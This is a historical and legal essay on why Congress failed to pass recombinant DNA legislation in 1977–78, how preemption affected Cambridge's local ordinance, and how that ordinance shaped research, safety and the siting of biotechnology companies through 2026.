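Four congressional committees held long hearings in 1977, according to Johnson, on bills that ranged from a complete moratorium to the licensing of laboratories. The administration's position began with a committee of federal agencies led by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director. He presented its conclusions on March 17, in a hearing recorded in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977). The agencies wanted a single set of national standards that preempted state and local law, because the hazards might cross local and even national borders. A state that passed an identical law could help with enforcement.

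Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on April 1, 1977. Berger dates it to 1976, but the 1977 date is confirmed by a page of the Congressional Record that Norman Latker, patent counsel at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), the NIH's parent department, sent to universities (Latker, in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*). The bill required the Secretary of HEW to turn the NIH guidelines into binding standards within 90 days. Under the bill, people could make or possess rDNA only in a licensed facility and as part of a registered project. Federal inspectors could enter laboratories and take samples, and employers could not dismiss workers for taking part in a proceeding under the act.

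The preemption clause barred states and towns from having requirements different from the federal ones or additional to them. But a town could apply for an exemption, and to grant it the Secretary had only to find that the town's rule was at least as strict as the federal rule. Cambridge's requirement that every P3 experiment use weakened bacteria would probably have qualified. The administration had therefore given towns much more freedom to set their own rules than Fredrickson's committee recommended, and this was presumably the change that alarmed Lederberg a week later. A White House official told Chira in 1978 that the original bill had contained no override clause. It did contain one, but the exemption would have left it with little effect on stricter local rules.

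Kennedy was already dissatisfied with the bill when he introduced it. He told the Senate that the public had a right to take part in decisions about the research, and asked witnesses to consider a commission made up mostly of people outside biomedical research. The Senate Committee on Human Resources adopted the idea in the version it reported on July 22. An eleven-member national commission, with six non-biologists, would replace the Secretary in setting safety rules and licensing facilities. The bill also required every licensed institution to put laypeople on its biohazards committee, and required the commission to examine the ethics of possible applications.

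Scientists fought the Senate bill, S. 1217, hardest. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist and recent president of the American Society for Microbiology, led scientific societies against it, although he found the House's version mostly acceptable. On October 26 the Senate placed S. 1217 on its calendar at the request of Robert Byrd, the majority leader, but never took it up.

### The House bills and the word "necessary"

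Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, kept enforcement with HEW. His main bill of 1977, H.R. 7897, had eleven co-sponsors. It protected commercial secrets better than the administration's draft, which Latker had criticized for omitting them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977), research designs and protocols were confidential, and an official who knowingly leaked protected material could go to prison for a year.

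That bill stalled too. On February 28, 1978, Rogers and Harley Staggers of West Virginia, the chairman of the full Commerce Committee, introduced a simpler one, H.R. 11192. Burke Zimmerman, of Rogers's staff, explained it in a background paper (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*). The bill would apply the NIH's rules on containment and on classes of experiment to everyone, public or private, for two years. The Secretary of HEW could inspect laboratories, stop the department's grants, impose a civil penalty of $5,000 or ask a court for an injunction. The penalty was aimed at companies, which had no grants to lose. A commission would study the technology in the long term but would not regulate it. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill.

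Both House bills had nearly the same preemption clause, and it was much tougher than the one Kennedy had introduced. To keep its own rule, a town would have had to show that the rule was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment. The town would have applied to the Secretary of HEW, so the department that issued the NIH's standards would also have decided whether Cambridge needed stricter ones.

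Zimmerman pointed out that the new bill's definition of rDNA limited what towns could regulate. Towns could have freely regulated any experiments that the statute itself left out of the definition. The drafters therefore defined rDNA broadly and let the NIH grant exemptions afterwards, so that towns could not regulate the exempted experiments either. Cambridge's ordinance had required the city's own approval for this kind of relaxation.

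*Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research: Only for Accidents?*, a 1978 law article, sets out the critics' case against the word "necessary." Courts had usually taken such a standard to require strict proof that an activity would cause significant harm. Nobody could prove this about rDNA, so a town might have to wait for people to fall ill before it could act. The article's notes cite *Reserve Mining*, in which a federal appeals court in 1974 let a company keep discharging mine waste into Lake Superior because nobody had proved that the waste was endangering health.

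A more generous reading was possible. According to Zimmerman, the bill's findings emphasized that the risk was uncertain, and a town could have argued that Congress, having regulated the whole country without proof of harm, was unlikely to require such proof from Cambridge. But the Secretary, and then judges, would have chosen between the readings, and a small town might not have wanted to pay for the lawsuit.

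The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce approved the bill in mid-March. Chira, in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, describes a quarrel over the preemption clause, which Staggers put to a voice vote. Opponents said Marc Marks of Pennsylvania had called for a roll call and Staggers ignored him. A consultant for Harvard thought Staggers had not heard him. An angry aide on the losing side admitted Staggers held enough proxies to win, so the missing roll call probably did not change the result. The committee's report of March 24, *Recombinant DNA act* (1978), went to the House with dissenting and separate views attached. The Committee on Science and Technology reported on the same bill on April 21.

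Both committees were working on H.R. 11192, although the law article describes them as approving different measures, one that barred local standards outright and one that allowed "necessary" ones. Chira found the "necessary" test in the Commerce Committee's version as well. The article quoted a newspaper on the outright bar, and the newspaper had probably simplified. Johnson's record shows that neither S. 1217 nor H.R. 11192 reached the floor.

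### Why Congress passed nothing

Many biologists thought the bills failed because the danger had turned out to be small. Berger summarizes the evidence they brought to Congress. Roy Curtiss, an expert on *E. coli*, calculated that the strain used in the riskier experiments had little chance of surviving outside the laboratory and could not pass its DNA to hardier bacteria. Stanley Cohen argued that bacteria and higher organisms already exchange genes in nature. While Kennedy's bill was still advancing, the journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that several people who had first raised the alarm were now convinced the work could be done in "absolute safety".

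Susan Wright, who had organized the petitions in Ann Arbor, was suspicious of this explanation. In her history of the controversy, *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that biologists had found only that one weakened strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to start an epidemic, but turned this into a general assurance of safety and used it to keep control of the research. Berger's account partly supports her. He reports that a conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had reviewed the recent experiments and found the risks "still speculative", which is much weaker than absolute safety. The finding about the weakened strain was still important, because most experiments used that strain.

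Congress felt no urgency because fear of recombinant DNA research was fading, whether justified or not. But that doesn't explain why H.R. 11192 failed, since the bill was mild and temporary, the NIH director had endorsed it, and Harvard was actively promoting it.

Lobbying explains the bills' failure in 1977 better than in 1978. The scientific societies wanted to stop Kennedy's commission, and they succeeded. Zimmerman put more weight on the many amendments about procedure and on scientists' misunderstanding of administrative law, but he had helped draft the House legislation and may have underrated the objections to it.

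Harvard wanted a federal law, provided it overrode Cambridge's ordinance. With two other universities it formed Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Harvard withdrew its support for Rogers's earlier bill when an amendment weakened the bill's power to override local rules, and Staggers then asked one of Harvard's lobbyists to draft a replacement. Rogers's staff found mistakes in the draft and wrote their own, but Chira reports in *Playing to Win* that a congressional aide still called the result "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Harvard's lobbying therefore did more to shape the House bill than to kill it.

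The dispute over preemption seems to have been the main obstacle to legislation in 1978. The Senate version of March 1 had no preemption clause, because Kennedy strongly supported towns that wanted stricter rules. Aides told Chira that the Senate would probably not pass a bill without one, and Harvard would not accept such a bill either. The White House tried to find a middle course. One of its officials said that Cambridge "seems to have worked out a liveable compromise", which he would hate to override. By June there were rumors on Capitol Hill that Kennedy might withdraw his bill.

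He had already looked for a way around it in late May, when he and Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois asked the Secretary of HEW to use section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, an existing law against the spread of communicable disease, to impose the NIH guidelines on everyone. The department replied that this might exceed the Secretary's authority. A year earlier, Fredrickson's committee had similarly concluded that no existing law clearly covered all rDNA work.

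Meanwhile the NIH was relaxing the rules that the bills would have extended. Environmentalists and some biologists accused it of hurrying to soften them before Congress could make them law. An NIH spokesman answered that the proposed changes were older than the legislation. Johnson's chronology shows that the NIH's advisory committee met to consider revisions in May 1977. That was well before H.R. 11192 but six weeks after Kennedy introduced S. 1217, so the spokesman was right only about the later bill. The revised guidelines took effect on December 22, 1978, too late to have caused either bill to fail.

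They did make the cause harder to revive. In January 1980 Stevenson introduced S. 2234, which would only have required people not covered by the NIH guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress took no action on that either. By then lack of interest alone was probably enough to stop a bill.

### What the failure left in law

Without a federal statute, towns kept whatever authority their states had given them. The closest thing to a court test of the Cambridge ordinance was Arthur D. Little's challenge to the city's ban on certain toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's opinion in that case, *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), shows how far a city's power to regulate public health could reach.

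The firm was testing small quantities of five chemical warfare agents for the Department of Defense. Its laboratory met every federal and state standard but was within several hundred feet of a residential neighborhood. In March 1984 the city's health commissioner prohibited testing, storing, transporting or disposing of the agents in Cambridge until experts had studied the danger. A consulting firm analyzed the hazards but declined to call them acceptable or unacceptable. A scientific advisory committee then called the hazards "unacceptable" in such a densely populated city, and the commissioner confirmed the ban.

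Arthur D. Little argued that the Constitution leaves national defense to the federal government. The court agreed, but found only a "speculative and indirect" effect on defense in this case. It held that local health rules carry a heavy presumption of validity, and that neither a vague federal policy nor a federal contract displaces them. It also preferred to err on the side of the town, because Congress can correct a decision that wrongly upholds a local rule, but a state cannot correct one that wrongly strikes a rule down.

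The burden of proof was therefore almost the reverse of that in the House bills, where Rogers's clause would have made a town show that its rule was necessary. The Massachusetts court made the laboratory show that the rule had no conceivable ground. Lynch, dissenting in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health & Hospitals*, complained that under this test a regulation survives whenever its necessity is debatable in any imaginable circumstances, however remote. The risks of rDNA had been debatable since 1974, so a Massachusetts town could expect to win a similar case over its rDNA rules.

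The decision left some questions open. It concerned a health commissioner's regulation of known poisons, whereas the rDNA rules were a city council ordinance addressing conjectural hazards. The firm did not claim a right of free inquiry, so the court did not decide whether one exists. The ruling also depended on Congress not having overridden local rules, which it could still have done with a clearly worded statute. The decision bound only Massachusetts courts, so Berkeley could have cited its reasoning but could not have relied on it.

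## Archives and location studies: what the rules did to safety, research and business

### The cost to research

In December 1976, five months into the moratorium, David Baltimore of MIT predicted that many of Cambridge's best researchers would leave unless the city lifted it. Harvard's biology chairman replied that he knew of nobody who would go (Mcginn, 1976, *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*). The historian Everett Mendelsohn suspected Baltimore of trying to gain leverage over the citizens' board, which was about to report.

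By then the ban had directly affected only one Harvard researcher, though badly. Tom Maniatis, a newly appointed assistant professor, was ready to clone a gene sequence in bacteria. "We had everything ready, and we couldn't do anything," he recalls in the Lasker Foundation's *Following a Different Track*. James Watson offered him a bench at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Maniatis told Mcginn that he might not come back even if the ban ended. Harvard lost him, but *Tom Maniatis*, an anniversary profile from his old department, Molecular and Cellular Biology, says the moratorium "liberated" him.

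The ordinance of February 1977 let P3 work resume, but Harvard still had nowhere to do it, so its biologists borrowed space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or further away. Harvard's own laboratory opened on Halloween 1978, and Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*, described two teams at work there behind reinforced glass doors. Leber and Distillations seem wrong to say that Harvard never used it for P3 experiments or never built it. The NIH relaxed its guidelines seven weeks after the opening, which may explain the confusion.

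Harvard's laboratory opened nearly 28 months after the council voted for a moratorium. The moratorium accounts for seven of those months. Most of the rest was probably construction time, though the quarrel may also have slowed the builders. Walter Gilbert's group, which ran one of Harvard's most competitive projects, worked for about a year in MIT's P3 laboratory, also in Cambridge. In July 1978, while Harvard's laboratory was still unfinished, the group produced bacteria that made rat proinsulin, a form of insulin.

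Gilbert's trip to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, is the most colorful evidence against the ordinance but probably the weakest. Scheffler writes that Gilbert feared delays under Cambridge's rules and used his connections through Biogen, a company he had helped to found, to do "pivotal" cloning experiments there. But Gilbert recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that his team flew over with a laboratory in a kit, worked for a month in a P4 facility, showering on the way in and out, and failed to make human insulin.

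According to the center's caption, a moratorium was to blame, but if Biogen, founded in 1978, helped to arrange the trip, Cambridge's moratorium had ended more than a year earlier. The P4 requirement came from the NIH's grading of experiments and would have applied to Gilbert at any American university. Cambridge did forbid P4 work, but the laboratories at Harvard and MIT were only P3. By September 1978 the California company Genentech and its collaborators had announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria, using a gene they had built artificially. Gilbert was working with natural genes, so he might not have been first even with a more lenient city council.

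The ordinance itself hampered research mainly through its rule on weakened bacteria, the kind of restriction Baltimore had complained about to MIT's provost. Melvin Chalfen, the health commissioner, conceded that many biologists felt "severely handicapped". But he thought that if no suitable bacteria existed, the rule gave biologists "a motivation to create them". Nobody seems to have counted the experiments the rule stopped. Time's *Doomsday* says most scientists "breathed a sigh of relief" at the city's decision, which would mean they were less upset than Baltimore.

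### The safety record

Cambridge had created a permanent committee to oversee the research, but in the spring of 1979 its chairman reported that it had lost so many members that there would be "no duly constituted committee" to enforce the rules. Scheffler found in the city's correspondence with Biogen that another ordinance had already repealed those rules by accident in 1978. The mistake came to light only when the company wrote in 1980 to ask about moving to Cambridge.

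The NIH guidelines still bound Harvard and MIT through their grants. But everything Cambridge had added, including the rule on weakened bacteria, had no legal force for nearly three years, until the council passed a new ordinance in 1981.

The best-documented accident happened on June 4, 1982, after the rules were back in force, when a technician at Biogen's Cambridge laboratory poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company had promised to sterilize its waste before it reached the sewers, and it was then negotiating for a pilot plant that would work at a hundred times the scale the city allowed. Biogen told the public that the bacteria were "not a dangerous organism". Its president sampled water from the sewer drains and had to answer to city officials. The spill delayed the plant, which opened the following year.

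Cambridge Day reported in 2026 that nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA in Cambridge or anywhere else. This doesn't show that the ordinance made Cambridge safer, because the city's record would be equally clean if the bacteria were harmless or if they were dangerous and the rules worked. Harm in places without rules would help distinguish these explanations, but no outbreak is known from Boston or Somerville, which had no rules until 1981, or from Cambridge, which had none in force from 1978.

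That suggests the organisms in common use posed little danger. The 1982 spill also suggests this, because the safeguard failed and no known outbreak followed. Neither fact rules out smaller harms. A mild infection in one technician could easily be mistaken for an illness caught at home, and for part of the period the city had no working committee to look for such cases.

Sam Lipson, who has chaired the committee since 1998, makes a more modest case for local rules. In *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector* (Lipson 2023), he told other health officials that most life science laboratories use noninfectious agents and pose "very low community risk". He thinks local oversight still improves training and gives companies a reason to take their internal safety committees seriously. His view is plausible, but he argues from experience and does not compare accident rates in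 regulated and unregulated towns.

Fear of the technology caused a safety problem. When someone accidentally set off a fire alarm at Biogen, the Cambridge Fire Department refused to enter the building because it did not know what was inside. Lipson now recommends that firefighters tour and drill in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. This would have been useful at Biogen even if all its bacteria were harmless.

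### Biogen and the 1981 ordinance

Biogen grew out of a 1978 meeting of scientists in Geneva, several of them from Harvard and MIT. It put its laboratories in different countries so that no single government could shut it down, which makes its choice of Cambridge surprising. When it decided in January 1980 to open an American laboratory, one of its investors warned that Cambridge's committee would limit its work and suggested neighboring towns.

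Scheffler uses the company's internal papers to show how it came to disagree. The American scientists on its advisory board insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT, which they said in practice meant being in Cambridge. A vice president then looked at neighboring communities. He found no suitable site in Somerville, officials in Malden, a few miles north, had raised concerns of their own, and the one plausible fallback was ten minutes away by car. He wrote that Cambridge had the strictest rules in the country, but that "the battle" had been fought there, while the surrounding communities were uncertain.

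The universities brought Biogen to the area, and the rules helped it choose between towns a few minutes apart. Biogen wrote to the city that Cambridge was "only a preference", which a prospective tenant had reason to say.

Two weeks after Biogen announced its plans, the Cambridge council decided that manufacturing was a different matter from research and recalled the citizens' board. University laboratories generally grew bacteria in volumes below ten liters, whereas a pilot plant needed at least ten times as much and full production needed thousands of liters. Biogen had thought the dispute was closer to over, and its lawyer, Kenneth Novack, told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that the city had already decided to allow the research under strict guidelines. Councillor Alfred Vellucci complained that a firm without federal money could tell the city "to go to hell". He was right, because the council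 had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance, which had covered such firms.

Residents asked practical questions about the laboratory's waste. Many buildings near Biogen's site had wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and leaked into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would drain into those pipes or into concrete ones. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the original board, wanted companies to pay for outside monitoring of their wastewater. Another former member, who called herself "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that she and her neighbors were "very, very frightened". Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste on the premises, which cost much less than hauling it away.

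Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees without much resistance. The only proposal it fought was that the city review its permit every year. The company was about to spend millions of dollars on the building and did not want to have the rug "pulled out from underneath" it. The city settled for an annual inspection instead.

The council passed the ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci dissenting. According to The Harvard Crimson, it allowed large-scale work under the NIH guidelines and required health checks for employees and advance warning of riskier research. Companies and universities had to share the cost of a professional enforcement staff. "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" asked Councillor Saundra Graham. Vellucci also worried about ants, fruit flies and rats, and got an amendment requiring laboratories to be "totally and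 completely free" of rodents and insects. Former mayor Daniel Hayes pointed out that this was impossible in buildings full of laboratory animals.

Biogen's president had discussed the ordinance's main provisions with the board, which helps explain why he said it held "no surprises". Later writers admire the stability in Cambridge, which Biogen partly negotiated for itself in the winter of 1980–81.

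### The Genetics Institute, and two companies in California

Mark Ptashne, the biologist behind the Harvard laboratory that had started the dispute, founded a company called the Genetics Institute in 1980. He and his colleagues wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transportation, and they found a former silversmith's building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules.

Somerville's lack of regulation did not help the company that tried to set up there. The company told the city that earlier safety fears were the work of "left wing radicals" and publicity-hungry conservatives, and Ptashne offered to swallow anything his laboratory made. An alderman asked how the people of Somerville were supposed to feel if the same technology had frightened scientists five years before. The aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider banning the work, so the company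 gave up in January 1981.

It then tried Boston, which also had no rules, and hoped to lease space from a hospital near Harvard Medical School. Residents of Mission Hill, next door, had spent years fighting a diesel power plant planned for the medical area, and they put up flyers asking whether DNA would be "more of the same". Hundreds came to a hearing. City Councillor Raymond Flynn introduced an ordinance, and local campaigners asked the city to keep companies out until they fully complied. After lobbying by the medical institutions, Boston adopted rules much like Cambridge's.

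The Genetics Institute opened in Boston but could not expand into manufacturing there, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci told him privately before the vote, "I'm going to roast you", and added that he wanted the company to come. Vellucci had good reasons to want the tax revenue, because Cambridge had lost much of its industry and a 1980 state law limited taxes on residential property.

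The episode shows that a town without rules could be harder to enter than one with strict rules, because the company had to argue its whole case from the beginning. It is weaker evidence that the company moved to Cambridge for the rules, since it had outgrown its Boston site. The company had also insulted the people whose permission it needed, and no ordinance could have prevented that.

Companies in California drew the opposite lesson. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the firm chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared further demands for regulation elsewhere. He said people in Berkeley were marching and chanting "we shall not be cloned". Cetus had chosen Emeryville for much the same reason. Scheffler also cites a 1988 study by Maria Rea and Suzanne Scotchmer, which suggested that Californian firms favored lenient or indifferent towns.

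### Did settled rules attract companies and lenders?

Maryann Feldman and Nichola Lowe made the best-known argument that the rules helped business in a 2008 article, *Consensus from Controversy*. They held that Cambridge's ordinance, which they called the most restrictive in the country, unexpectedly created a good environment for business and anchored the industry there. In their account, open debate had informed residents and involved them in the decision, so the public had already made up its mind when later companies arrived. Vellucci himself attended Biogen's ribbon-cutting and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", a remark that *From Controversy to Cure* takes from their history.

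Feldman and Lowe relied heavily on MIT's oral history archives and their own interviews with entrepreneurs and activists. These are good sources for why people stayed, but poor ones for how many companies went elsewhere because of the ordinance.

Scheffler adds company papers and, more originally, an argument about construction loans. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to any other use. Venture investors wanted their money to pay for scientists, so a young company had to borrow from a conventional bank to build. Banks had little idea how to value a discovery not yet made, but they understood the risk of delay, and angry neighbors could hold up a building for months. Lenders could take a city permit as evidence that this risk was small. Chalfen reported that banks and landlords asked the city committee for proof that a company had gone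 through the committee's approval process.

Timing mattered a great deal to the biotechnology firm Repligen, whose business plan required a working laboratory by January 23, 1986. In December 1985 the firm showed the committee slides of its containment measures, including a concrete basement with a 31-inch-high dam in the doorway, and asked for quick approval. The committee scheduled the final inspection for January 21.

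Even with the permit, financing remained difficult. In 1992 an executive of Vertex, another Cambridge company, complained that banks would sooner lend to a pizzeria. Repligen's landlord, David Clem, had questioned the scientists as a city councillor in 1976. He later mortgaged his home to build laboratories, but his partnership went bankrupt in 1993. Lenders evidently cared about local approval, but they cared more about whether a company had any income.

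The industry's own survey, from 1990, gives the thesis only mixed support, though it is often read as backing it. Two-thirds of the companies feared that local regulation would be an obstacle. They said they preferred rules that worked smoothly and "without harassment", and the accompanying report praised Cambridge because its rules "would not change precipitously". That sounds more like a preference for predictable rules than a liking for regulation itself. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, the local trade association, had helped to commission the report and wanted towns to adopt predictable rules.

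The council had taken up the old complaint about a patchwork of local rules, but it looked to the towns rather than Congress for a remedy. In the early 1990s it offered them a model ordinance based on the NIH guidelines and Cambridge's procedures. The model gave the local board of health responsibility for approvals and did not require public hearings, which left out much of what admirers of the citizens' board had valued. In 2009 the council began rating the state's 351 communities from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for biotechnology. Zoning and sewers counted, but the clearest way to reach platinum was to pass an ordinance like Cambridge's.

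By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had recombinant DNA rules. The number shows that regulation and the industry were compatible and that towns thought rules would please companies, but not that the rules attracted them. A town may pass an ordinance because a developer is already asking about a site, or because it wants a better rating.

Nearness to Harvard and MIT is a much simpler explanation for the industry's location, and *David Clem* (Scheffler 2023) gives it a good deal of weight. Small companies wanted to be within walking distance of the universities, where they could hire people and pick up unwritten knowledge. East Cambridge also had cheap, empty factories, and federal tax credits covered up to a quarter of the cost of restoring them. Developers such as Clem knew how to get permission to use the buildings. All of this would have helped Cambridge under almost any ordinance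 short of a ban.

The Bay Area is hard to reconcile with the view that strict rules were important. Its industry grew faster at first, and in 1982 *The New York Times* gave looser regulation as a reason. This doesn't refute Feldman and Lowe, because South San Francisco may have offered companies the same assurance of being left alone that Cambridge offered through its permits. If so, the important factor was predictability, which a town could provide without an ordinance. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, Scheffler said that the idea of regulation anchoring business "does not have a lot of pull" in economic theory, and the Cambridge evidence alone should not change many economists' minds.

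A proper test would need a city with similar universities, investors and buildings but no rules. Boston and Somerville came closest, since they shared Cambridge's universities. But both passed ordinances in 1981, so the comparison lasted about a year and involved very few companies. The evidence from that year favors the settled rules. The universities probably mattered far more than the rules to the region's growth over the following four decades.

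The rules attracted laboratories more than factories. Chalfen (1990), in *Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level*, counted 24 permits for research and pilot facilities and none for manufacturing plants, whose absence he attributed to crowding and the price of land. By 2026, according to Lipson, 130 companies held permits. Robert Neer, who helped write the 1981 rules, told Cambridge Day that people surely found them a nuisance but that they "turned out to be pretty easy to follow".

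### The ordinance today

The current ordinance dates from 1993, and the city added a regulation and a set of procedures in 2009. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) requires everyone who uses recombinant DNA to hold a permit, renewed each year, and to accept inspections. Each institution's safety committee must include a community representative approved by the city. Permit holders must report a potentially hazardous release within 24 hours, and violations carry a fine of $300 a day. P4 work, now called BL4, is still illegal. The ordinance no longer includes the earlier rule on weakened bacteria or the search for them in workers' intestines, but it keeps the clause on rodents and insects.

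Cambridge also trusts the NIH more than it did. The city no longer has to approve each relaxation of the NIH guidelines, and changes take effect there unless the health commissioner acts on them within 60 days. But if the NIH should "discontinue or abolish" its guidelines, the last version stays in force in Cambridge.

That clause may soon matter, because on August 19, 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a new biosafety policy. The draft covers natural disease organisms as well as engineered ones and is meant to reduce red tape for low-risk work. It would bind all biomedical research involving biohazards at any institution that takes NIH money, and other companies could follow it voluntarily. Comments closed on October 19, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) had scheduled the final policy for the fall. The policy would take effect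 six months after publication.

The Cambridge ordinance is unclear about what would happen then. Its definition of the guidelines includes later "substitutions", which suggests that the new policy would become the city's rule too. But the NIH would also be discontinuing the old guidelines, which suggests that the old ones would stay in force locally. The health commissioner could probably decide by approving or rejecting the new policy. Either way, Cambridge would still require companies without NIH money to follow rules that are voluntary for them under federal policy.

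The city's routine work has continued as before. Deliverome Bio presented its request for a laboratory permit on June 11, according to the Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for that day, and inspectors walked through its premises two months later. The committee's *Agenda* (2026) for September 10 lists that inspection and several others, some of which the city did from photographs, but it does not list the NIH's draft.
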